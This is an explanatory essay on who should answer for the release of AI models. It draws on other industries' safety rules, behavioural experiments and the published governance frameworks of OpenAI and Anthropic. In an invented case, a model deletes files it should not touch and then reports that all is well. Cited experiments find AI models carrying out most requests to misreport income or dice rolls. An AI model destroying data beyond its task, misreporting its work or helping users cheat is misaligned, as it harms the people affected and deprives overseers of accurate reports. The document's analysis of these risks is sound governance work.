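One case under the regime closely resembles an AI release. In 2018 TSB moved millions of customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts. The bank had relied on a supplier's assurance that the system was ready. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure the bank managed the supplier properly.

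The table compares the rules.

| | Nuclear power | British workplaces and oil platforms | US airlines | British banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the duty | The licensee | The employer; on an oil platform, usually the operator | The airline, through a named accountable executive | The bank, with a named senior manager for each area |
| Can they delegate it? | No | Tasks only | Tasks only | Tasks only, with reasonable supervision |
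| Is official approval a defence? | No | No, though following recognised good practice usually satisfies the law | No | No; regulators approve the manager, not each decision |
| Who has stop authority? | The licensee and the regulator | The employer and the regulator | The executive, the captain, the dispatcher and the regulator | The bank's management and the regulator |
| What penalty does a person face? | Depends on national law | A fine, prison or a ban from running companies | The safety management rules set no separate penalty for the executive | A fine or a ban from the industry; prison for some decisions that cause a bank to fail |

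### An invented release

Suppose a company called Larkfield wants to release an AI model that can operate office software unsupervised. In 8 of 400 test runs, the model deletes files it should not touch and then reports that all is well. The safety team objects in writing and asks for six more weeks. Larkfield sent its safety case to the regulator two months ago and has heard nothing. The chief executive reads the objection, assumes the regulator would have complained if there were a serious problem, and releases the model. A month later, the model wipes records at several hospitals, and some patients miss urgent treatment.

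Under rules like those for nuclear plants, Larkfield could not have released the model, because it had not satisfied the regulator. Under rules like the general British ones, a company needs no permission for most activities, so the regulator's silence would not have prevented the release or excused Larkfield from its duties. The regulator may have done its job badly, but that does not reduce those duties.

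The main question under the British test would be whether waiting was reasonably practicable. Say that the delay would have cost £30 million and cut the chance of a £500 million disaster from 5% to 1%. The expected saving is

0.04 × £500 million = £20 million.

An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits favours releasing the model, but the British test probably favours waiting, because £30 million is not grossly disproportionate to £20 million and Larkfield would have to prove that it is.

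Now suppose Larkfield could have spent £1 million on a simple program that blocks deletions, cutting the chance of disaster to 1.4%. Waiting as well would have saved only another £2 million, a fifteenth of what waiting would have cost. Larkfield could then reasonably have overruled the safety team, as long as it added the program first.

The chief executive did neither, and would have a weak defence under most of these rules, because they controlled the release, had a written warning and did nothing about it. A British prosecutor could argue that they consented to the offence, and a bank regulator could easily show that someone in that position could have done more.

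The case is harder if the head of safety softened the objection, so that the chief executive read only that "minor issues" remained. The executive did not knowingly accept the danger in that case, but may still be guilty of neglect if they should have asked what the issues were, especially if they had made it known that they didn't want bad news. The head of safety would be at fault too. The engineers who accurately reported the deletions did most of their job, though Goodin would want them to check that the warning had arrived.

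The safety team still had no power to stop the release. Larkfield could copy the airline dispatch rule and require the head of safety's signature as well as the chief executive's. An overcautious head of safety might then block a harmless release, so the board could hear appeals. If directors had to record their reasons for overruling the head of safety, it would be clear afterwards who had accepted the risk.

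### Scapegoats, silence and paperwork

Naming one responsible person can give a company a scapegoat. The company may find it easier to blame a manager than to admit that its whole schedule was reckless, and that manager may have had little power, as Elish fears. Airlines reduce this danger by naming someone who controls the budget, and British law reduces it by keeping the company guilty even when the manager is guilty too. HSE warns that badly judged prosecutions could make senior managers refuse explicit responsibility for safety. It suggests that investigators ask whether the person controlled the matter, had earlier warnings or missed obvious steps, and whether several levels of management share responsibility.

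Fear of punishment can also keep people quiet. An engineer who has misread a test log will be slower to admit it if they could lose their job, and the mistake may go uncorrected in the meantime. Aviation addresses this with "just culture", which a 2014 European Union regulation defines as a culture that does not punish front-line staff for actions in keeping with their training and experience, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. American pilots who break a rule by accident can usually avoid a fine or suspension if they report it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA.

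The psychologist James Reason suggested separating honest error from recklessness by asking whether a colleague with the same training might have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, blaming the individual will probably do little to prevent similar errors. At Larkfield, an engineer who misread a log after a double shift would pass this test, but a manager who deleted the eight bad runs from the report would not.

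Reason's test works less well when a whole organisation has gradually come to accept unsafe practices. If Vaughan is right about NASA, many other managers would have accepted the eroded O-rings, so the test would clear almost everyone. That may be fair to people who inherited the practice, but investigators should then look at whoever had the power to change it. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that who decides which acts were reckless matters more than where they draw the line. An employer could call an inconvenient engineer reckless and excuse its own executives, so an outside body is probably a better judge.

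Just culture is more forgiving than British law, which can punish a director for ordinary neglect under Section 37. The difference is defensible because just culture mainly protects front-line staff, while directors have more time to think, can ask for help and set the conditions in which others work. A company can protect an engineer who reports a mistake and still punish an executive who ignores the report.

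Safety cases can also turn into paperwork, as the Nimrod's did. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards. They want the people who write a safety case to record each doubt and either refute it or openly accept it as a remaining risk. They also suggest counter-cases, in which someone argues that the system is unsafe. These methods make doubts harder to overlook, but a company could still fill its safety case with trivial doubts that are easy to answer. A better sign that safety cases are more than paperwork is that some have delayed or stopped a release.

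### What AI can borrow

Bloomfield and Rushby compare AI companies' safety frameworks with the methods engineers use for systems such as aircraft flight controls. The engineers first describe the system's surroundings and what it has to do. They look for ways it could cause harm, set safety requirements, and check that these cover every hazard. Then they specify how the system will work, build it, and verify that it meets the specification and the requirements. Finally, they bring the evidence together in a safety case.

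According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the system met its requirements. The requirements themselves were wrong or incomplete, as when Boeing did not address the danger that one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS.

General-purpose AI models make nearly all of these steps harder. A developer may not know whether a customer will use its model to write poems or to run a chemical plant, so it cannot list all the hazards. Engineers also don't understand in detail how a model works, which makes the model hard to verify. Bloomfield and Rushby think red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, gives very low confidence in the model's safety.

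They suggest surrounding the model with simpler programs that check its actions, like the one that could have blocked deletions at Larkfield. They also recommend considering how much harm a bad release decision would do before anyone noticed, and whether the company could recover from it. This supports releasing a model in steps, but only if somebody checks for harm at each step and can stop the next.

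Bloomfield and Rushby want a safety case to state both how safe a system is and how confident its engineers are. Engineers who are 95% confident should expect to be wrong one time in twenty. For aircraft, the target may be less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Testing a single aircraft for that long would take about 114,000 years, so even a long run of good test results isn't enough, and engineers also need strong reasons to believe that the design is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby describe themselves as outsiders to AI, and companies have since revised some of their frameworks, but this limit on testing still applies.

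Their argument also affects who should be the duty holder. The FAA certifies software only as part of a particular aircraft. By analogy, a company that builds a model into a hospital system should be responsible for the dangers of that system, and the developer should tell the company what the model can't do safely. But if a criminal uses the developer's own chatbot to break into a bank, no other company is involved in deploying the model, so prime responsibility falls more naturally on the developer.

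*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works often stress how the two technologies differ. AI is software, so inspectors find it harder to track than uranium, and it advances faster than institutions can respond. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology. People also agree less about the risks of AI than they did about those of the atomic bomb after Hiroshima.

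These differences make it harder to rely on a regulator than on the developer. A regulator that cannot verify what a model will do may have to delay every release or approve some on trust. The same problem strengthens the case for giving the developer prime responsibility, because the developer knows the model best. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where a nuclear policy would not work for AI, because we can learn from why it would fail.

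Some of the works Hatz reviews draw on nuclear liability laws, which often direct claims to the operator, limit what it must pay, and require insurance or a government guarantee. Directing claims to one company would spare victims of an AI accident from working out which of many contributors to sue. But limiting damages would bring back the problem Shavell identified with companies that cannot pay for all the harm they cause.

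A nuclear operator can keep prime responsibility throughout its plant's life because it stays in control of the plant. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot recall the copies, and Hatz notes that this has no direct nuclear parallel. A duty to fix problems after release would achieve little for such a model, so the developer would have to meet most of its responsibility beforehand.

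## What experiments and field trials show about accountability

The rules of other dangerous industries assume that people take more care when a duty is clearly theirs and they expect to have to explain how they carried it out. Psychologists and economists have tested parts of this assumption in laboratories, and a few have done so in working factories. Nobody appears to have tested it on the release of an AI model, so how well each experiment applies to AI depends on how closely it resembles such a release.

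### One witness or five

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put 72 students at New York University in separate rooms for a discussion over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. In one recording, a man who had said he was prone to seizures began to stammer, choke and beg for help, and the system cut him off about two minutes later. The students could not hear how the other listeners reacted, so they could not tell whether anyone had already gone for help.

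The table shows how many people reported the seizure before the voice stopped. The last column gives the calculated chance that at least one witness would do so, assuming the witnesses act independently. For five witnesses, it is 1 − 0.69^5 ≈ 0.84.

| Witnesses, as the student believed | Students tested | Share who reported in time | Chance that at least one witness would |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 85% |
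| 2 | 26 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 84% |

Four extra witnesses did not improve the victim's chance of getting help before the voice stopped, and they made help slower. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone witnesses had gone for help, but nobody in the groups of five had. Engineers who have all seen the same fault have a similar reason to hold back, because they face a volunteer's dilemma, and a late report may be useless if the launch is the next morning.

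The students who did nothing were concerned about the man. Many had trembling hands and asked whether he was all right, and Darley and Latané thought they were still trying to decide what to do. Those in the larger groups said the presence of others had not affected them, so a company is unlikely to learn much about this effect by asking its engineers whether they would speak up.

Groups of 13 are too small for the exact percentages to be reliable, but later experiments confirmed the general pattern. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled decades of research with more than 7,700 participants and found that people were less likely to help when others were present. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, probably because people recognise them more quickly. In an earlier experiment by Fischer, reported by the British Psychological Society, participants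 saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small, 50% of those who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those who had company. When he was large and looked dangerous, 44% of those who were alone and 40% of those who had company went to help.

Results from real emergencies can be even more encouraging. In *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), Philpot and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them, and someone was more likely to intervene when more people were present. Unlike the students, these bystanders could see what everyone else was doing.

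Engineers will probably report an AI model that openly attacks a hospital during a test, however many of them see it. An ambiguous result, such as a model that deletes a few files in 400 runs, is more worrying. In the seizure experiment, 26 of 65 students said afterwards that they hadn't known exactly what was happening. If engineers recorded their reports in a shared log, they would at least know whether a colleague had already reported a problem.

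### Handing the decision to someone else

An executive can also pass a decision to a subordinate. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) studied how this affects punishment. Students in Zurich played for money in groups of four. Player A could divide 20 points equally, giving everyone five, or unfairly, giving A and player B nine each and two receivers one each. In some versions, A could let B choose instead, and B gained just as much as A from the unfair split. One of the receivers could then spend a point to take away up to seven from the other players.

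When A made the unfair choice, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from A. When A delegated and B made the same choice, they took only 1.31 from A and 3.96 from B. Players in A's position seem to have expected this. Only 17% delegated when nobody could punish them, compared with 56% when the receivers could. After punishment, A earned an average of 5.93 points by delegating, 4.80 by choosing fairly and 4.73 by choosing unfairly.

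The receivers did not learn to see through this over ten rounds. They kept sparing A, whose rate of delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five. Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, found that A could shift blame even to an intermediary who had only unfair options.

Decision-makers did not escape punishment by having someone else announce their decision. In *Shifting blame*, Garofalo and Rott found that receivers punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily when the spokesperson told them about an unfair split than when the decision-maker did. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how the spokespersons delivered the news.

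In Bartling and Fischbacher's game, delegation changed who was blamed far more than it changed the outcome. When receivers could punish, about 39% of groups ended up with the unfair split with delegation, and 38% without it. But both players knew exactly what each option would do, whereas an executive may delegate a release to someone who knows the model better. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that delegating makes releases more dangerous. It better supports the claim that outsiders will blame an executive less for delegating, which gives the executive a selfish reason to do so.

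OpenAI's chief executive can designate someone else to decide on a release. A rule like the one for airlines' accountable executives would make that power less useful for avoiding blame. The rule would have to be firm, because receivers in the Zurich experiment did not hold A responsible on their own when A delegated the decision.

### Handing the task to a machine

AI gives managers another way to delegate. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid participants between one and six cents for each die roll they reported, depending on the number. Nobody else saw the die, so they could lie. The first two experiments, with 597 and 801 participants, had very similar results.

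People were much more willing to cheat when they didn't have to state the lie explicitly. About 95% of those who reported die rolls themselves were honest. When people instead gave a machine an exact rule for what to report, about 75% asked for honesty. That figure fell to about half when they chose the data that would train the machine, and to about 15% when they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

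In another experiment, Köbis and colleagues compared human agents with AI models that received written instructions. In the die-roll task, people did not ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to, but the machines complied more often. Across this task and one about reporting taxable income, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money, while the AI models carried out about 60% to 95%. The most effective safeguard tested was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's request. General reminders about honesty were much less effective.

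The models in that experiment, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, and current ones may respond differently. The finding about people is more likely to still hold. A manager who tells an AI agent to "get the safety report ready for Thursday's launch" has not asked it to leave out the bad test runs. The agent might leave them out anyway, whereas a human analyst might refuse. A company that automates this work should therefore record the instructions given to the agent as well as the report.

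Delegating to machines can also improve behaviour. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports an experiment in which delegation increased cooperation in a game where a group must work together to avoid a shared loss. The effect probably depends on what people can gain by being vague.

### Whom people blame when an AI causes harm

Some recent experiments ask outsiders to judge the people behind an AI system. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked 159 people from Britain and the United States to judge a scenario in which an AI hacked bank accounts. In one version, the user ordered the hacking. The developer's tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other version, the user asked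 only for money, and the developer had not run the tests.

Participants blamed the developer about equally in both versions. They did not seem to regard skipping a test as much better than ignoring its result, and Thompson would probably agree. However, the user also behaved worse in one version than in the other, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the developer's conduct.

Participants rated each party on its own scale from 0 to 100, so they could have blamed everyone fully. Yet they blamed the user less than participants had in an earlier experiment that left out the developer, especially when the user had asked only for money. Ratings of the AI were nearly the same in both experiments. These participants seem to have made the mistake Goodin warns against, dividing blame among the humans as if there were a fixed amount of it.

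Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, gave 199 Americans descriptions of accidents involving generative AI. Participants had to split 100% of the fault, as some juries do, among the victim, the user, the company deploying the system and the AI. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. They then learned that the law does not treat an AI as a person who can be at fault, and had to divide the 100% again among the other three.

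One participant first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The participant then gave the AI none, raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and cut the company's to 30%. The company would have had 55% if it had taken on the AI's share. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the victim or the user. Some participants may have scaled up all the remaining shares in proportion. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift towards the victim or the user in 26 of 95 judgements.

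This gives a company a reason to describe an accident as something its AI did. If a jury accepts that description and then has to leave the AI out, the company may pay less. But the participants were online volunteers who read short descriptions. They heard no lawyers argue each side and had no fellow jurors to persuade them.

Neither experiment included a regulator or an auditor, so they don't show whether people would blame a developer less because an official had approved the release. That comparison matters most to a developer deciding how far to rely on approval. The experiments also measure only whom people blame, and people can blame the wrong party.

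### When having to explain helps

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on how people make decisions when they know beforehand that they will have to explain them. The results depend heavily on what people know about their audience and whether they have already taken a position.

People who have to justify a decision tend to adopt their audience's view if they know it, which saves them the effort of working out their own. If they don't know it and have not yet committed themselves, they tend to think harder and look for objections the audience might raise. If they have already committed themselves, they tend to look for reasons why they were right. According to Lerner and Tetlock, accountability is most likely to produce careful thought when people learn about it before they form an opinion, and when the audience is well informed, cares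 about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and is more interested in how they decided than in any particular answer.

Release reviews can easily fail to meet several of these conditions. If the chief executive has announced a launch date, the reviewers know which answer would be welcome. If they approved the previous model, criticising the same weakness in the new one means admitting an earlier mistake. NASA's managers had told Thiokol's managers plainly what they thought of Thiokol's advice about Challenger before Thiokol's managers reconsidered it. A company could reduce the pressure by having reviewers write down their judgements before hearing the executive's view, and explain them to people with no stake in the launch date.

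Most of this research used students, but *Do the Right Thing* tested working staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that the people they answered to would accept, rather than the most accurate information. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) point to evidence that people who must justify their method often consider more information, both relevant and irrelevant. Accountability could therefore make a safety report longer without making it more useful.

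In a 2017 interview with Julie Beck, Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. A proposal to make someone at an AI company accountable for a release therefore has to specify whom they answer to, and when.

### Judging the method or the result

A company can hold reviewers accountable for how they reached a decision (process accountability) or for whether it turned out well (outcome accountability). Tetlock and Mellers compare the two for intelligence analysts in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*. Like release reviewers, these analysts must judge uncertain dangers from incomplete evidence.

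Outcome accountability can punish people for bad luck and encourage them to manipulate the measure of success. Managers at the food company H. J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before, so they changed the timing of shipments to make growth look steady. If an AI company paid its safety staff more when there were fewer serious incidents, they might become slower to call an incident serious.

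Process accountability avoids punishing bad luck, but people may learn to go through the steps without doing the real work, as happened with the Nimrod's safety case. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews the psychological experiments and describes both the benefits of judging process and the blind spots in this research.

Either kind of accountability can also make reviewers more cautious without making them better at telling dangerous models from harmless ones. Tetlock and Mellers imagine analysts who are equally good at recognising countries that are building nuclear weapons, but who demand different amounts of evidence before raising an alarm. An analyst who demands less evidence will miss fewer weapons programmes but wrongly accuse more countries. Similarly, a reviewer who is punished only for approving dangerous models can avoid punishment by rejecting every model. The company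 would therefore learn little from a fall in dangerous releases about whether its reviewers had improved, unless it also counted the harmless models they had blocked.

Some banks combine the two approaches by rewarding traders for profits made within set risk limits. Traders who break the limits can be dismissed even if they made a great deal of money. An AI company could similarly reward executives for successful releases but penalise anyone who skipped a required test, whether or not harm followed. It could also give its reviewers a mix of sound models and models with planted faults. The company could then judge reviewers by results without waiting for a disaster, and see how often they raised false alarms.

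### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best field evidence about auditor independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting plants had to submit reports by outside auditors whom they chose and paid themselves. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

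For these plants, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff returned to a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy. The other plants hired auditors as before.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also cut pollution, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters.

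A lack of skill is unlikely to explain these results, because some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. But the trial made several changes at the same time, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from choosing the auditors at random, paying them centrally or rechecking their work. An AI company that adopted only one of these changes could not count on the same benefit.

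More inspections had much less effect in another trial in Gujarat. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues doubled the rate of government inspections at randomly chosen plants, but compliance rose only slightly. The regulator's own inspectors were already good at picking out the worst offenders, while the extra visits went to plants at random. This is a reason for an AI regulator to let experienced staff decide which models need the closest examination, even if it also makes some random checks.

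### Inspections and voluntary promises

Workplace inspections in California had a clearer effect. The state's safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in high-risk industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost by 26% at the inspected workplaces, relative to the others. The study found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put companies out of business.

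The inspectors could impose fines and require employers to fix hazards, but the trial cannot separate the effect of these powers from that of the advice employers received. The trial is evidence against the claim that outside safety checks must do serious economic harm. That claim is harder to test for an AI developer, since a few weeks' delay might cost it much more than an inspection costs a factory.

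*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examines Responsible Care, a programme American chemical companies launched in 1989 after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow the industry's own codes of safety and environmental practice, but at the time the programme had no outside checks and did not penalise members who broke their promises.

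King and Lenox followed 3,606 American chemical plants from 1987 to 1996 and found that members of Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary safety programme, were reducing their pollution more slowly than other companies. Companies with worse pollution were more likely to belong, so the programme itself may not have slowed them down, and they might have improved even more slowly without it. But the results don't support the hope that companies will keep safety promises that nobody enforces.

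### From students and factories to an AI company

The findings from experiments and field trials match most closely on how people respond to an audience. In the experiments that Lerner and Tetlock reviewed, people leaned towards what they knew their audience wanted, and in Gujarat auditors gave the plants that paid them the readings those plants wanted. Since students with little at stake and professionals with a business to protect behaved in much the same way, some people who review AI models will probably do the same.

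Penalties also mattered in both settings. In Zurich, when A could not delegate, the share of fair choices rose from 35% to 63% once receivers could punish unfair ones. In California, injuries fell after visits from inspectors who could impose fines, while Responsible Care, which was not backed by such a power, produced no visible benefit. The Zurich results also suggest that the threat of punishment encourages people to make somebody else decide, an effect neither field study examined.

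The Zurich students earned about $20, while an executive at a frontier developer may have a fortune and a reputation at stake. Those stakes could make the executive more careful, but they also give the executive more reason to hide a bad result or hire a compliant auditor. Unlike the students, the executive can consult lawyers, knows the other people involved, and will have to work with them again after the launch.

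The Gujarat reforms would also be harder to carry out in AI. A second team can measure the smoke from the same chimney a few days later, but there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is. Random assignment works well when there are many qualified auditors. If only three organisations can test a frontier model properly, each will audit the same few developers repeatedly and may want to stay on good terms with them. A regulator could still pay the auditors from a common fund and ask a second team to repeat some of the tests on the same version of the model.

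Researchers couldn't easily repeat the Californian study with AI companies either. Workplace injuries are common enough for researchers to detect a 9.4% difference among 818 workplaces, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, and the worst accidents may happen once or never. Researchers would have to measure more frequent events, such as how often reviewers find planted faults or a second team reaches the same result. They could also tell a randomly chosen half of the reviewers which decision the executive prefers, and see whether those reviewers approve more of the faulty models.

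The outside auditors that several AI companies promised to hire in 2026 would be a natural place to start. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor and nobody repeats the auditor's tests, the arrangement will resemble Gujarat's before the trial.

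## What AI companies' own rules say about who approves a release

An outside audit can improve a release only if someone has to read the audit and can act on it. The largest AI developers have published frameworks that set out who assesses a model, who approves its release and who can overrule that approval. These frameworks establish formal authority, but they are poor evidence of how people use that authority, and each company can rewrite its own framework.

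OpenAI's main rulebook is still its Preparedness Framework, whose latest version appears to be the one from 15 April 2025. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a second framework to show how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union, but it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. Anthropic's rulebook for its Claude models is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

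| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the model? | OpenAI's staff, with outside experts when OpenAI thinks the model needs deeper testing | Anthropic's own experts, who draft a Risk Report every three to six months |
| Who recommends? | The Safety Advisory Group | No separate body, though colleagues and usually some outsiders comment on the draft |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
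| Who can reverse the decision? | The board, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | The policy gives nobody this power expressly |
| Who outside is told? | The public, through test results and reasons that OpenAI may shorten or redact | The public, through a redacted Risk Report, and in some cases outside reviewers |

### A model's route through OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to release, major new agents that only its staff will use, and significant changes to an existing model, such as publishing its weights. When it is unclear whether the framework applies, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

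OpenAI next runs automated tests, for which it chooses in advance the scores that would suggest a model has become dangerous. The group receives the results in the Capabilities Report and can decide that a high score is misleading or ask specialists for a deeper study. This flexibility is useful because a model may answer biology questions well without being able to help anyone grow a pathogen. But it also means that no test result automatically blocks a release.

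If the group finds that the model has crossed a threshold, staff have to list the ways it could cause severe harm, match each with protections, and give evidence that the protections work. A model rated High needs adequate protections before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. The group tries to keep any requests for further work "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

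The chief executive makes the final decision and, like an airline's accountable executive, controls the resources for safety work. Members of the advisory group serve one-year terms, and the leadership decides whether to reappoint them. A member who objects too often could therefore lose their seat without being dismissed.

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, the most dangerous level, but GPT-6 Astra reached that level before the update. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way and that most of the text dated back to 2023. The existing rules required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes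 partial pauses in training and stricter security requirements. These measures may well have satisfied the rule, but OpenAI was still defining what counted as adequate safeguards when it already had the model, and it also judged whether it had met that standard.

The same post describes a better rule for tests and training runs. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing is therefore the default when staff are unsure, whereas at the release stage, doubts stop a model only if the chief executive, the board or its committee decides they should.

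### The committee that can halt a release

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls it and can appoint and remove all its directors. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a memorandum with California's attorney general also strengthened the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds.

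The committee can stop a launch, but the Preparedness Framework does not require its consent beforehand. Suppose OpenAI plans ten releases in a year and the committee has time to study seven. The other three go ahead, whereas they would wait if every release needed the committee's consent. A consent rule would also delay some harmless models, and it might tempt a busy committee to sign without reading, as the Nimrod's reviewers did. But people would be less likely to mistake the committee's silence for approval.

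The committee is only partly independent. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

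OpenAI's history also shows that a board can have the legal power to make a decision but be unable to make it last. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Four days later he returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety, so the episode is weak evidence about releases. Still, a committee considering whether to halt a popular product would have reason to worry about similar pressure.

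In Europe, the company responsible for a model's compliance may not be the one that decides to release it. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the European Union's code of practice, and its directors oversee severe risks for that purpose. But the framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI makes deployment decisions, and under that framework the chief executive decides. OpenAI does not explain whether the Irish directors could refuse a release that the chief executive had approved.

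The two frameworks also define severe harm differently. The Preparedness Framework defines it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer framework includes single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cost over $1 billion. A model that might help someone kill 200 people could therefore meet only the second definition.

### Two approvals at Anthropic

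Anthropic's experts write a Risk Report assessing its public models and some models that only its staff use. After colleagues criticise the draft, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The officer is an employee who runs the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The job includes approving relevant releases, checking major contracts, overseeing resources for safety work and deciding what the policy means.

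Requiring two people to approve the report is a stronger check than asking one of them for advice. But Anthropic does not say what happens if they disagree. A rule like the one for airline captains and dispatchers would make clear that the officer could stop a release that the chief executive wanted.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, normally hear about the decision afterwards. The chief executive and the officer must promptly send both bodies their decision, the report and the internal criticism. Anthropic does not issue a Risk Report with each new model, so it can release a model between reports before either body has seen a full report on it. If the new model is significantly more capable than those already analysed, Anthropic must at least publish an analysis of the risks.

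Outside review can come even later. Anthropic must obtain it if a report both covers a model that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research and omits important information from its public version. The trust can also ask for a review at any time. Reviewers receive the report within a week after the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within another 30 days. Their criticism could arrive 37 days after the board received the report, and longer after the executives approved it. Anthropic hopes to complete reviews earlier in future.

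Until February 2026, Anthropic was publicly committed under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. It issued five versions of the policy between then and July. Version 3.0, of 24 February, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. That version also introduced Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals that Anthropic (2026) describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

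The later versions made smaller changes. Version 3.1, of 2 April, clarified that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it to. Version 3.2, of 29 April, strengthened oversight the most by letting the trust demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, of 26 May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 reduced the number of employees entitled to see an unredacted Risk Report from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200.

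Anthropic notes that these employees could raise concerns if the public version hid too much. This is a volunteer's dilemma, since each of them may leave it to someone else, and asking a few of them by name to compare the two versions would be an easy remedy. Staff who do complain have some protection. They can report a breach anonymously and choose a recipient other than the officer, and the board receives quarterly updates on such reports.

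### Founders, trustees and shareholders

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. According to Stokel-Walker, its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and the trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The founders control the other three seats through their votes.

The arrangement limits the power of investors who want faster releases, since they cannot outvote the founders or remove the trust's directors. It is less clear how well it restrains the founders, who include the chief executive. The trust's four directors can outvote the three elected by the founders, but only if all four agree. The founders also helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve Anthropic's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

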